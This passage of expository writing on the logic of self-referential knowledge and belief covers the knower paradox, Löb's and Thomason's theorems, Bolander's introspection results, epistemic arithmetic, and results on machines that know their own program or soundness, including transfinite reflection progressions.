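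The paradox does not even need necessitation, which gives the agent knowledge of every theorem when the argument uses only a few. Bolander's proof instead assumes that the agent knows logic and arithmetic, knows that its knowledge is factive, and knows whatever follows by modus ponens from what it knows. The proof then uses the same reasoning twice, once outside the operator K and once inside it.

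| Reason | What we can prove | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| diagonal lemma | λ ↔ ¬Kλ | K(λ ↔ ¬Kλ) |
| factivity | Kλ → λ | K(Kλ → λ) |
| from the two rows above | ¬Kλ | K¬Kλ |
| from the first and third rows | λ | Kλ |

The ¬Kλ in the middle column contradicts the Kλ in the right-hand column. If the agent's knowledge is factive but the agent does not know this, the right-hand column stops after its first entry, and the agent cannot prove λ, although we still can.

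The same conflict appears in possible-worlds models. If every world in a model is accessible from itself, λ ↔ ¬Kλ cannot be true at all of them. Suppose it were. If Kλ were true at some world w, then λ would be true at w, since w is accessible from itself, and the equivalence would make Kλ false there. So Kλ is false at every world, which makes λ true at every world. But then Kλ is also true at every world, which is a contradiction.

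The equivalence can still hold at some worlds. Let w see itself and v, let v see only itself, and let λ be true at w alone. At w, λ is true and the agent does not know λ, so the equivalence holds, but it fails at v. Because w sees v, the agent at w does not know the equivalence, and so avoids contradiction. When the diagonal lemma proves the equivalence, however, necessitation implies that the agent knows it.

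The operator ⊡ escapes the knower paradox even though ⊡φ, "φ is true and the agent believes φ", obeys all the S4 laws inside T. Its knower sentence λ would have to satisfy λ ↔ ¬(λ ∧ □λ). By propositional logic this implies both λ and ¬□λ, and necessitation turns λ into □λ, so a consistent T has no such sentence. The diagonal lemma does not produce one either, because it only lets λ refer to its own code inside a predicate, and the first λ in λ ∧ □λ is the sentence itself, outside any predicate.

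### Agents that merely believe they are sound

Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) shows what goes wrong if we try to avoid the paradox by dropping factivity, so that beliefs can be false, and requiring only that the agent believe Bφ → φ. On Smullyan's island, every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the claim that the native is a knight. The rules of the island make k ↔ ¬Bk true, and the visitor believes this equivalence. The visitor is a "type 1" reasoner, who believes every tautology and whose beliefs are closed under modus ponens.

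Suppose first that the visitor never believes anything false but does not assume this about himself. If he believed k, the native would have spoken falsely and k would be false. So he never believes k, and the native is a knight. Similarly, a sound theory cannot prove its Gödel sentence, although the sentence is true.

A "conceited" visitor believes Bφ → φ for every φ. He reasons that if the native were a knave, the native's statement would be false, so the visitor himself would come to believe k. Since he assumes his beliefs are never wrong, he infers that k would then be true, and concludes that the native must be a knight. But the visitor now believes k, which makes the native's statement false and the native a knave. Smullyan remarks that a more modest visitor would not have made this mistake.

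The visitor believes k and therefore also ¬Bk, so he believes k while believing that he doesn't. Anyone who can inspect both his beliefs and his opinions about them will see the mismatch. His beliefs are not yet inconsistent, however, since they don't include both a sentence and its negation.

Positive introspection makes the mismatch a contradiction. If believing k leads the visitor to believe Bk, he believes both Bk and ¬Bk, and so believes everything. This is essentially Richmond Thomason's theorem of 1980. As Perlis presents it, the agent believes arithmetic and satisfies four conditions:

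- Bφ → BBφ
- B(Bφ → φ)
- Bφ for every valid φ
- B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

It follows that the agent believes every sentence. The proof is the right-hand column of the table for the knower, with B in place of K and one added use of positive introspection. It requires the agent to believe itself sound but doesn't assume factivity, so the result holds even if the agent is often wrong.

Löb's theorem explains the same collapse sentence by sentence. Each instance of B(Bφ → φ) yields Bφ, so an agent that trusts itself about everything believes everything. Smullyan calls a reasoner "modest" if he believes Bφ → φ only when he believes φ. His "type 4" reasoners satisfy the conditions behind Löb's proof and believe that they do, so by the theorem they are all modest if they can form the necessary self-referential beliefs.

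Bolander found a further inconsistency that does not involve self-trust. His agent believes logic and arithmetic, has beliefs closed under modus ponens, and never believes a contradiction. It also has perfect introspection, so when it believes something, it believes that it does (positive introspection), and when it does not believe something, it believes that it does not (negative introspection, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ). The inconsistency arises from a sentence λ for which λ ↔ ¬Bλ.

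1. If the agent believed λ, it would believe ¬Bλ, by the equivalence, and also Bλ, by positive introspection. Its beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe λ.
2. By negative introspection it then believes ¬Bλ.
3. By the equivalence it therefore believes λ, which contradicts line 1.

Bolander comments that an agent risks inconsistency even when its axioms make no claim about how its beliefs relate to the truth. But negative introspection indirectly makes the agent trust its own beliefs. If the agent believes φ, it also believes the weaker claim Bφ → φ, which says that φ is true if the agent believes it. If it does not believe φ, it believes ¬Bφ, which also implies Bφ → φ. An agent that can always tell what it does not believe therefore trusts itself about everything, and Thomason's theorem applies to it.

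### Three standard logics

S5, the most common logic of knowledge, adds negative introspection to S4. KD45, the most common logic of belief, omits factivity but has distribution, necessitation, both kinds of introspection and the axiom ¬B⊥, which makes the agent's beliefs consistent. In the table, "yes" means the logic satisfies the listed assumptions, so the consequence follows once the relevant self-referential sentence is available. The three results that mention arithmetic also require the agent to know or believe arithmetic.

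| Result | Assumptions | Consequence | S4 | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löb 1955 | necessitation, distribution, positive introspection | the agent believes Sound(φ) only if it believes φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Kaplan and Montague 1960 | factivity, knowing one's own factivity, knowing logic and arithmetic, distribution | contradiction | yes | yes | no |
| Montague 1963 | factivity, necessitation | contradiction | yes | yes | no |
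| Smullyan's conceited reasoner | belief in one's own soundness, belief in tautologies, closure under modus ponens | a false belief | yes | yes | yes |
| Thomason 1980 | belief in one's own soundness, belief in logic and arithmetic, distribution, positive introspection | the agent believes everything | yes | yes | yes |
| Bolander 2003 | consistency, belief in logic and arithmetic, distribution, both kinds of introspection | contradiction | no | yes | yes |

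Positive introspection is not among S5's listed axioms, but Ahrenbach derives it from factivity and negative introspection. KD45's "yes" entries for Smullyan and Thomason follow from the argument above about negative introspection.

KD45 also fails more directly. Its axiom ¬B⊥ states that the agent is consistent. By necessitation, the agent believes this, and by Löb's theorem it then believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom. This argument does not use negative introspection, so removing that axiom would not remove the contradiction.

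### Do epistemic logics contain such sentences?

S4, S5 and KD45 are consistent as logicians usually present them. Their K or B is an operator, and no formula λ is provably equivalent to ¬Kλ. A defender can therefore reply that the table describes logics that nobody uses.

Ahrenbach argues that the defence proves too much. People can think about sentences such as "I do not know this sentence", and any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well, so a logic without them cannot describe such reasoners. He adds that many epistemic logics already contain self-reference in the form of common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of φ when φ is true, everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. Logicians capture the whole series with

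Cφ ↔ φ ∧ E(Cφ),

where E means "everyone in the group knows" and Cφ appears on both sides.

The example of common knowledge does not support his conclusion, because Cφ occurs positively on the right-hand side, that is, under no negation and not in the "if" part of a conditional. If we write X for Cφ, making X true at more worlds never makes φ ∧ EX true at fewer. A finite model therefore always has a solution. To find it, we start with X true at every world, make X false wherever φ ∧ EX is false, and repeat. X never becomes true again at a world where we made it false, so the process stops, and X is then true exactly where φ ∧ EX is.

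In the Löb sentence X ↔ (KX → q), X occurs negatively because it is in the "if" part of the right-hand side, so making X true at more worlds can make that side true at fewer. In a model with a single world, accessible from itself, where q is false, the equation becomes X ↔ ¬X, and the procedure alternates between true and false forever. For this reason, the modal μ-calculus, a logic built for circular definitions, permits only those in which the defined variable occurs positively. S5 with common knowledge is consistent and does not contain the sentence that Löb's proof requires.

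A positive equation may instead have more than one solution. On the same single world, Henkin's equation X ↔ KX holds whether X is true or false. If φ is true, the equation for common knowledge also holds either way, and logicians choose the solution that makes Cφ true at the most worlds. A negative occurrence is not always harmful, because the contradiction comes from combining negative self-reference with an operator that the agent trusts. X ↔ ¬□X has a solution in GL because no world in GL's finite models sees itself.

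Ahrenbach's other argument, that capable agents can form such sentences, survives this objection, and Bolander gives an example in which nobody intends to form one. A robot in a world of toy blocks has no information about a striped block and wants to record this. It adds to its knowledge the sentence φ, "I know no sentence that mentions the striped block". In symbols, φ is

∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬Kx).

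But φ itself mentions the striped block. The robot has just recorded φ as something it knows, so by factivity φ is true, which means the robot does not know φ. This is a contradiction, even though φ had the ordinary purpose of recording what the robot had yet to find out.

The robot's sentence contains Kx, where x is a variable, which an ordinary modal operator does not allow. Perlis argues that a reasoning agent needs this expressive power anyway. It should understand remarks about the result of replacing one expression with another, such as "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have known whom you meant". He shows that modal operators are no longer safe once the language can describe and assert such replacements.

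One of his proofs uses an operator Sub. For any formulas P, Q and A, Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to the result of replacing every occurrence of A in P except the last with Q. Pick any atomic formula P and let N be ¬Sub(P, P, P). Now consider

Sub(N, N, P).

The formula N contains P three times. Replacing the first two occurrences with N gives ¬Sub(N, N, P), so Sub(N, N, P) is equivalent to its own negation. The contradiction comes from Sub alone, without any knowledge or belief operator. Sub asserts the result of a replacement, so it works much like a truth predicate.

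Perlis therefore also gives a version in which truth by itself causes no trouble. He uses a truth predicate based on work by Gilmore and Kripke, which avoids the liar paradox by replacing "it is not true that φ" with "it is true that not φ". Arithmetic with this predicate is consistent. He then adds an S5 knowledge operator and constructs a sentence λ equivalent to

¬K True(⌜λ⌝).

The repair does not affect this sentence because no negation stands directly in front of True, so True(⌜λ⌝) is equivalent to λ. By necessitation and distribution, K True(⌜λ⌝) is then equivalent to Kλ. It follows that λ ↔ ¬Kλ, which leads to a contradiction by Montague's argument. Combining the truth predicate with K is therefore inconsistent, even though K remains an operator throughout and each is consistent on its own.

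Grim (1993), in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, reaches a similar result without a truth predicate. He extends a weak arithmetic with quantifiers over propositions and pairs every formula with a closed formula that serves as its code. An operator can then apply to the code of a sentence, just as a predicate applies to its number, and Grim proves a diagonal lemma and the knower paradox for such operators. He grants some force to the objection that an operator on codes is really a predicate, but points out that predicates and operators can then no longer be distinguished by whether they attach to terms or to sentences. In his view, the danger depends on how much the language can express. An agent that uses an operator is safe only while it cannot talk about its own sentences in general.

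### Languages that leave these sentences out

Every inconsistency proof above applies an axiom to a sentence like λ. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept K as a predicate but restricted the sentences to which the axioms apply. Their "regular" formulas, in Bolander's slightly simplified definition, are built up as follows:

- every atomic formula without K is regular;
- combining regular formulas with ∧, ¬ or ∀ gives a regular formula;
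- if φ is regular, so is Kφ.

The axioms that lead to Montague's contradiction and those that lead to Thomason's are each consistent if they apply only to regular sentences. An agent can then believe and know Kφ → φ for every regular φ.

No regular formula contains Kx with a variable x, so the axioms do not apply to "I know nothing about the striped block" or to "everything I believe is true". The agent can affirm its soundness for regular sentences one at a time, but it cannot use the axioms to reason about the general claim. Bolander observes that an operator would work just as well for regular sentences, since a modal language can express all of them.

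In 1998, Morreau and Kraus enlarged the permitted class by adding special variables for propositions, a predicate P for "is a sentence" and a truth predicate. Their language can express "everything the agent believes is true", and they proved that the same axioms remain consistent for the larger class. Bolander points out that this theorem is weak because none of the axioms requires P to apply to anything. If P applies to nothing, every claim about all sentences is trivially true, and the consistency result follows almost immediately from the earlier one.

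Bolander draws a graph of all the agent's sentences, with an arrow from one sentence to another if the meaning of the first depends on the second. A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself. He leaves such sentences out of the axioms and obtains consistent theories in which the agent can reason about many sentences that quantify over its knowledge. He also gives a new definition of "about" under which the robot can consistently record its ignorance of the striped block.

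Perlis's remedy handles the elder brother example by starting with a consistent theory that does not mention belief and adding Bφ → φ for every sentence φ in its language. The extended theory is consistent because every new axiom holds when B is interpreted as truth in a model of the original theory. The agent can now accept "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one" without accepting that it has an elder brother. However, the agent loses full necessitation, since it believes the theorems of the original theory but may not believe the new axioms. It therefore accepts that its beliefs about brothers are reliable, but may not believe that it accepts this.

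## Limiting what the agent knows about itself

Another approach applies the axioms to every sentence but gives the agent less knowledge of itself. The agent might not know what it believes, that its knowledge is true, or which program produces its beliefs.

### Dropping positive introspection

Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection, one of the four conditions that Löb's proof needs. He insists on keeping self-referential sentences, and the other two conditions, distribution and necessitation, are standard in modal logic. His two "Löb-safe" logics each have operators K for knowledge and B for belief, and differ in one axiom.

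| Axiom | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and the same for B | both |
| Factivity | Kφ → φ | both |
| Consistent belief | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | both |
| Knowledge entails belief | Kφ → Bφ | both |
| Reasonable Belief | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | first only |
| Supported Belief | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | second only |

Both logics also have modus ponens and necessitation for K. Necessitation for B follows, because the agent believes whatever it knows.

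Under Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. Supported Belief requires only that such an agent does not know that it fails to know φ. This is weaker, because knowing something implies believing it, but it still excludes some ordinary states of mind. For example, someone with one ticket in a large lottery may believe that the ticket will lose and know that he does not know it will.

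Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, Bφ → BKφ, which he calls Overconfident Belief. Under this axiom, whenever the agent believes something, it also believes that it knows it. Since knowledge entails belief, BKφ implies BBφ, so the axiom would restore positive introspection (Bφ → BBφ). Negative introspection for belief, combined with Reasonable Belief, would also restore it, and he leaves that out too.

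Ahrenbach gives a Kripke model in which positive introspection fails, to show that it does not follow from the remaining axioms. Three worlds are enough for such a model. The second column below lists the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs at each world. The worlds compatible with its knowledge are those plus the world itself.

| World | Compatible with its beliefs | p | Bp | BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
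| u | u and v | true | true | false |
| v | w | true | false | false |
| w | w | false | false | false |

At u the agent believes p, but it does not believe that it believes p, because v is compatible with its beliefs and at v it does not believe p. Reasonable Belief holds at u because the agent knows everything it believes at u, and u is itself compatible with those beliefs. In a plain chain, where only v is compatible with the agent's beliefs at u, the axiom would fail because the agent at u would believe p and also believe that it does not know p.

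Ahrenbach's other model refutes Löb's formula B(Bp → p) → Bp with two worlds, w and v. Only v is accessible from either world, and p is false at v. The agent does not believe p at v, so Bp → p is true there. At w, the agent therefore believes Bp → p but does not believe p. Perlis wanted this result for a man who trusts his own beliefs about whether he has an elder brother but does not believe he has one.

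### Montague's test

The two-world model shows that Löb's formula does not follow from the listed axioms. It does not show that the formula stays unprovable once the logic contains self-referential sentences, which the model cannot accommodate. The only world accessible from v is v itself, so a sentence λ equivalent to ¬Bλ would be true at v if and only if it were false there.

Adding these sentences makes the logic of knowledge inconsistent. Ahrenbach does not discuss Montague's 1963 theorem, but both of his logics keep factivity and necessitation for K, and the theorem requires no other assumptions about K. If λ ↔ ¬Kλ is an axiom, factivity yields λ, and necessitation then yields Kλ. This is a contradiction, because λ is equivalent to ¬Kλ.

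A sentence much like one of Ahrenbach's own also leads to the contradiction. He argues that a logic of knowledge must be able to handle "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". Changing the 2 to a 3 gives a sentence σ for which σ ↔ (Kσ → 1+1=3).

1. Kσ → σ, by factivity.
2. Kσ → (Kσ → 1+1=3), from line 1 and the equivalence.
3. Kσ → 1+1=3, from line 2.
4. σ, from line 3 and the equivalence.
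5. Kσ, by necessitation.
6. 1+1=3, from lines 3 and 5.

Positive introspection appears nowhere in this derivation, so blocking Löb's theorem is not enough to make a logic of knowledge safe.

Distribution, consistency and necessitation, which mention only B, are jointly consistent even if B is a predicate and the agent believes arithmetic. This can be shown by interpreting B in stages. At stage 0, let B hold of any sentences. At each later stage, let Bφ be true if and only if φ was true at the stage before. The truths at a stage are consistent and closed under modus ponens, so distribution and consistency hold from stage 1 on. If φ holds from some stage on, Bφ holds from the next stage on, so necessitation leads only to sentences that also hold from some stage on. Every theorem therefore holds from some stage on, and 0 = 1 is not a theorem because it is false at every stage. A sentence λ equivalent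 to ¬Bλ alternates between true and false, so positive introspection fails for it at every other stage.

Such an agent can believe that it is consistent, which no consistent agent satisfying D1 to D3 can do. Its consistency, ¬B⊥, is an axiom, so the belief follows by necessitation. It still cannot believe that it is sound. Suppose B(Bφ → φ) were a theorem for every φ. The instance for λ would yield Bλ and, with the equivalence, B¬Bλ. Necessitation would turn Bλ into BBλ, so the agent would believe both Bλ and ¬Bλ, a contradiction.

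Positive introspection is also harder to drop than it looks in the modal language. If the agent believes what T proves and B stands for Prov, T proves the axiom whether we want it or not. We can drop it only if B is some other predicate, or if the agent cannot identify its beliefs with the theorems of T.

### Leaving factivity true but unknown

A different change rescues K without giving up positive introspection. *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, by the logician Samuel Alexander, divides the axioms into global ones, which the agent fully trusts, and local ones, which are true but may be unknown to the agent. Necessitation then applies to a theorem only if its proof uses no local axiom. The system S, which contains the modal truths about a sound theory, already has this form, with the axioms of GL as global axioms and the soundness axioms as local ones.

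Alexander proves that the following system is consistent, even though K is a predicate and the diagonal lemma applies to it:

- **Global:** the axioms of PA, distribution and positive introspection.
- **Local:** Kφ → φ, for every sentence φ.

Montague's argument stops halfway. We can still prove λ, but the proof uses factivity, so we cannot go on to Kλ.

John Myhill proposed in 1960 to apply necessitation only to arithmetical sentences. His restriction depends on the form of a sentence rather than, as in Alexander's rule, on how we proved it. The difference matters when we know more arithmetic than the agent does. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is true of the natural numbers, but PA cannot prove it. Suppose we describe an agent that knows only PA, and add to our own axioms both the theorem and the claim that the agent does not know it. Because the theorem is arithmetical, Myhill's rule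 lets us infer that the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. If both additions are local axioms, the description is consistent.

Making factivity local does not resolve every paradox of knowledge. The surprise examination still leads to a contradiction, because deriving it requires only that the students know the teacher's announcement and can observe that no test has taken place so far.

If K is an operator, the agent in the Goodstein example can even know that it does not know the theorem. An agent that satisfies D1 to D3 can know such a thing about itself only if it is inconsistent. The proof for operators takes a nonstandard model of PA in which Goodstein's theorem is false and interprets Kφ as "φ is true" in that model. All the global axioms hold in this model, including the one about the agent's ignorance, so they do not imply the theorem. By Tarski's theorem, this interpretation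 would be impossible if K were a predicate.

### Epistemic arithmetic

Stewart Shapiro's epistemic arithmetic (1985) makes full use of this freedom. It adds an operator K to the language of PA. The agent knows logic and arithmetic, and its knowledge obeys distribution, factivity and positive introspection. The agent also knows all of this about itself, so K(Kφ → φ) holds for every φ.

If we interpret K as truth, all the axioms hold, so epistemic arithmetic is consistent. But no computer can list all arithmetical truths, and the agents of interest are machines, whose knowledge a program could list. Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, builds a machine that knows its own factivity, simplifying earlier arguments by Shapiro and Timothy Carlson. Let E be a theory that contains PA, factivity, and axioms to the effect that the agent knows logic and arithmetic and can apply modus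 ponens. Now interpret Kφ as

φ is true and E proves φ.

Factivity holds because only truths count as known. The other axioms of E also hold, since whatever they require the agent to know is both true and provable in E. Factivity is an axiom of E, so E proves Kφ → φ. This conditional is also true, so the agent knows it. Since all the axioms of E are true, everything E proves is true, and the condition "φ is true" in the definition is redundant. The agent therefore knows exactly the theorems of E, which a program can list.

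This agent escapes the knower paradox because K is an operator, so the diagonal lemma supplies no sentence λ equivalent to ¬Kλ. That protection disappears if the agent learns which program lists its knowledge. Number all computer programs, and let Wₑ be the set of numbers that program e lists. An agent that knows it runs program e satisfies

K(Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ)

for every sentence φ. The right-hand side of the equivalence is a formula of ordinary arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that an agent cannot have this knowledge and also know its own factivity. Alexander gives a short proof:

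1. λ ↔ ⌜λ⌝ ∉ Wₑ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Kλ ↔ ⌜λ⌝ ∈ Wₑ, because the agent runs program e.
3. Kλ ↔ ¬λ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Kλ → λ, by factivity.
5. λ, because if λ were false, line 3 would give Kλ and line 4 would give λ.
6. Kλ, because the agent knows lines 1, 2 and 4 and can draw the same conclusion.
7. ¬λ, from lines 3 and 6, which contradicts line 5.

Knowledge of factivity enters only at line 6, where the agent has to know line 4.

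### Knowing that one is some machine

An agent may know that it has a blood type without knowing which one. Reinhardt asked whether a sound agent could know in the same way that it is a machine. He distinguished two claims, for formulas φ(x) with one variable:

- **Knowing which program:** ∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)
- **Knowing that there is a program:** K∃e ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

If φ(x) is "program x runs forever", the second formula means that the agent knows that some program lists exactly the programs the agent knows to run forever. Epistemic arithmetic refutes an instance of the first formula. Reinhardt called the second formula the strong mechanistic thesis and conjectured that it is consistent with epistemic arithmetic. Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000.

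The axioms in Carlson's theorem are those of epistemic arithmetic plus the claim that the agent's knowledge is listable, and the agent knows all of them. Call this theory M. The natural interpretation of Kφ is "M proves φ", which makes the listability claim true immediately. But to show that factivity, Kφ → φ, is true, we have to show that everything M proves is true, and factivity is itself an axiom of M, so the argument is circular. Interpreting Kφ as "φ is true and M proves φ" makes factivity immediate, but then the argument for listability is circular, because we can't show that a program lists those sentences unless we already know that the axioms of M are true.

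Carlson avoided the problem by splitting knowledge into stages, as Alexander explains in *Fast-collapsing theories* (2018). The operator K^α means "the agent knows by time α". The times are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2, ... come ω, then ω + 1, and much later ε₀, the first ordinal that satisfies ω^ε₀ = ε₀. The axiom K^αφ → φ becomes available only after time α, so its truth depends only on earlier axioms, and one can prove all the axioms true by induction on time. Positive introspection becomes K^αφ → K^βK^αφ with β later than α, because the agent needs time to notice what it knows.

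The last step is to remove the times. Carlson showed that the stages "collapse" at ε₀, ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on, meaning that if φ mentions only times before ε₀·n, the agent knows φ by ε₀·n exactly when it knows φ by ε₀·(n + 1). At these stages, one can therefore erase the superscripts and recover the single operator K. The proof requires induction up to ε₀·ω and deep results about the structure of the ordinals.

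Alexander proves a weaker theorem by elementary means, with induction only up to ω·ω. His agent still knows that its knowledge is factive and that it is a machine, but its knowledge need no longer satisfy positive introspection. Distribution, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), remains true, but the agent need not know the instances in which K is nested more deeply in φ than in ψ.

Carlson's theorem bears on an old argument about minds and machines. Kurt Gödel thought that his incompleteness theorems establish that either no machine can produce exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind can, or there are mathematical truths that such a mind can never prove. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that the theorems establish the first alternative. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) formulates the debate in a system with axioms for truth, for provability in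 a formal system and for what the idealised mind can prove. The system proves Gödel's disjunction, but results of Reinhardt and Carlson show that it does not prove the first alternative, so an argument for that alternative needs some further assumption. An idealised mathematician who knows that her mathematics is sound can conclude that she is not any particular machine she could identify as herself, but not that she isn't a machine.

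### A machine that knows its own program

The opposite trade is also possible. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs an agent that knows exactly which program it runs, and whose knowledge is true, but which does not know that its knowledge is true. He starts with infinitely many candidate theories. For each number n, the theory Σ(n) contains:

- the axioms that the agent knows all logically valid sentences, and that its knowledge obeys distribution and positive introspection;
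- the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain K;
- for every formula φ(x), the axiom ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ program n lists the pair (x, ⌜φ⌝));
- all sentences that result from putting numerals for the variables in a valid formula;
- Kφ, for every φ on this list, including those this line adds.

Factivity is missing. The third line means "program n lists what I know", which is wrong for most values of n. For example, if program n lists nothing, Σ(n) implies that the agent knows nothing, which contradicts its other axioms.

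We next need an n for which the third line is correct. Given any n, an algorithm can write a program that lists all the pairs (x, ⌜φ⌝) for which Σ(n) proves φ(x). Let f(n) be the number of that program. We can now use Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which is the analogue for programs of the diagonal lemma for sentences. It guarantees that for every computable function f there is some n for which programs n and f(n) list the same things. For such an n, program n lists exactly what Σ(n) proves, even though Σ(n) itself mentions n.

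With n fixed, Alexander defines a model. Its numbers are the ordinary natural numbers, and Kφ is true in it if φ follows from Σ(n). Each axiom of Σ(n) is true in this model:

1. The agent knows every valid sentence, because every theory proves them.
2. Distribution holds because the consequences of Σ(n) are closed under modus ponens.
3. Positive introspection holds because a proof of φ uses finitely many axioms. Σ(n) also contains the claim that the agent knows each of these, and from there it proves Kφ.
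4. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers.
5. The axioms about program n are true by the choice of n.
6. If φ is an axiom of Σ(n), it follows from Σ(n), so Kφ is true.

Factivity is now easy to prove. Suppose Kφ is true. Then φ follows from Σ(n), and since all the axioms of Σ(n) are true in the model, so is φ. This proof avoids the circularity Carlson faced, because factivity is not among the axioms whose truth we had to check. But it relies on all of Σ(n) being true in the model, and the agent has no counterpart of this step. By Reinhardt's theorem, the agent could not accept factivity for every φ without contradiction.

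Once the agent has learned its own program, it knows its own soundness only in trivial cases. It can replace K with a formula of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma gives it self-referential sentences about its own knowledge. Its knowledge also obeys D1 to D3, so Löb's theorem applies, as it does to an agent that reasons about Prov. The agent therefore knows Kφ → φ only if it already knows φ.

In Weaver's example, a machine and its assistant both run program number e, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine learns from the report that program e lists A. If the machine is an agent of Carlson's kind, it knows KA → A but does not know that e is its own program, so it cannot infer KA. If it is an agent of Alexander's kind, it recognises the program and infers KA, but it does not know KA → A. So neither kind of agent can accept A without checking the proof.

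### Several machines

The machine could accept the report if it knew both the assistant's program and the assistant's soundness. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies infinite families of machines that have such knowledge of one another. An order determines which machines vouch for which, and a program can list the pairs it relates. The order is well-founded if it contains no infinite descending sequence, so that starting from any machine and repeatedly moving to a lower one always comes to an end. For every well-founded order of this kind, Alexander proves that there are two families of sound machines:

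| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Whose soundness does a machine know? | that of every machine below it | its own and that of every machine below it |
| Whose exact program does it know? | everyone's, including its own | that of every machine below it |
| What does it know about the other programs? | nothing further to know | that each machine has some program |

These families extend the two single-machine results. In the first family, each machine knows its own program but not its own soundness, and in the second it is the other way round. In both, a machine knows the program and the soundness of every machine below it, so Weaver's machine could accept a lower assistant's report without reading the proof. The assistant would then need a different theory from the machine's.

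The proof for the first family uses the recursion theorem once for all the machines together, then works upwards through the order. An axiom about the soundness of a lower machine is true if that machine's own axioms are true, which the proof has already established. The proof for the second family needs Carlson's stages, because each machine also has axioms about its own soundness.

If the order has an infinite descending sequence, there are no such families, provided the machines also know some elementary facts about ordinals. Alexander adds a predicate to the language for "x codes an ordinal" and gives every machine three rules:

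- 0 codes the ordinal 0.
- If n codes an ordinal, 2ⁿ codes the next one.
- If program n produces an output for every input, and every output codes an ordinal, then 3·5ⁿ codes the least upper bound of those ordinals.

A machine's rank is the least ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it can prove that some number is a code. If one machine knows the program and the soundness of another, it knows a program that lists every number the other can prove to be a code, and it knows that all these numbers really are codes. By the third rule, it can prove that a further number codes the least upper bound of the ordinals they code, so its rank is higher than the other machine's. An infinite sequence of machines, each knowing the program and the soundness of the next, would therefore produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist.

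The same argument rules out a machine that knows its own program and its own soundness, since its rank would have to be higher than itself. For machines that know the three rules, this is a new proof of Reinhardt's theorem that does not use a sentence like λ. The argument also rules out an endless line of sound machines in which each builds the next and knows the next one's program and soundness, because each machine would need a lower rank than its builder.

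The condition about ordinals is necessary. Alexander proves that, without the added predicate, both kinds of family exist for some orders that are not well-founded. If they existed only for well-founded orders, one could define well-foundedness using just arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, which is known to be impossible. The proof is indirect and does not identify any such order.

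## Affirming soundness from a stronger theory

In Alexander's families of machines, a machine can know the soundness of any machine below it. The most direct way to place one theory above another in this sense is to take the agent's theory T and add a reflection principle for T to its axioms. Let RFN(S) be the uniform reflection principle for a theory S, and let

T₀ = T and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + RFN(Tₙ).

If T is sound, every sentence in RFN(T) is true, so T₁ is sound, and so are all later theories. T₁ proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. It does not prove the same about itself, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as it did to T. An agent that moves from T to T₁ can affirm all the beliefs it held before the move, but not all the beliefs it holds now. To affirm those, it has to move to T₂, and so on.

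An agent that reasons in PA + "PA is inconsistent" cannot consistently add the reflection principle even once, because its theory refutes Sound(0 = 1).

### Beyond the finite stages

Let T_ω be the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some Tₙ. T_ω therefore proves reflection for every Tₙ but not for T_ω, and the agent can continue with T_ω₊₁ = T_ω + RFN(T_ω). Alan Turing introduced such transfinite progressions in 1939, using local reflection, and Solomon Feferman studied progressions using uniform reflection in 1962.

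The step after ω requires choosing a formula that picks out the axioms of T_ω, because the provability predicate in RFN(T_ω) depends on one. T_ω has infinitely many axioms, so the formula has to give a rule. Two rules can pick out the same axioms even when T cannot prove that they do. A progression therefore depends on an ordinal notation, a computable way of presenting the ordinal, as well as on the ordinal itself.

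Turing found out how much depends on the notation. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every number x, ...", where a computer can check each x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 along which the progression proves it. A standard version of his argument, applied to Goldbach's conjecture, uses a theory L that is the union of infinitely many stages. The rule for stage n is:

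- if no even number up to n is a counterexample to the conjecture, stage n is Tₙ;
- otherwise, stage n is L + RFN(L).

The rule mentions L, which the rule itself defines, but Kleene's recursion theorem permits this. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then some stage is L + RFN(L), so L contains RFN(L).
2. L therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem L is inconsistent.
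3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2, so T proves that if L is consistent, the conjecture is true.
4. L + RFN(L) proves that L is consistent, so it proves the conjecture.

If the conjecture is true, the exception never applies, L has the same axioms as T_ω, and L + RFN(L) is a sound theory at stage ω + 1. But someone who does not know whether the conjecture is true cannot know this, so they have no reason to trust L. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that the repeated assertions of consistency contribute nothing to the proof, because the truth of the sentence is encoded in the description of the theory. Turing himself wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", since using it to prove Fermat's last theorem would amount to assuming the theorem in the choice of notation.

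### Feferman's completeness theorem

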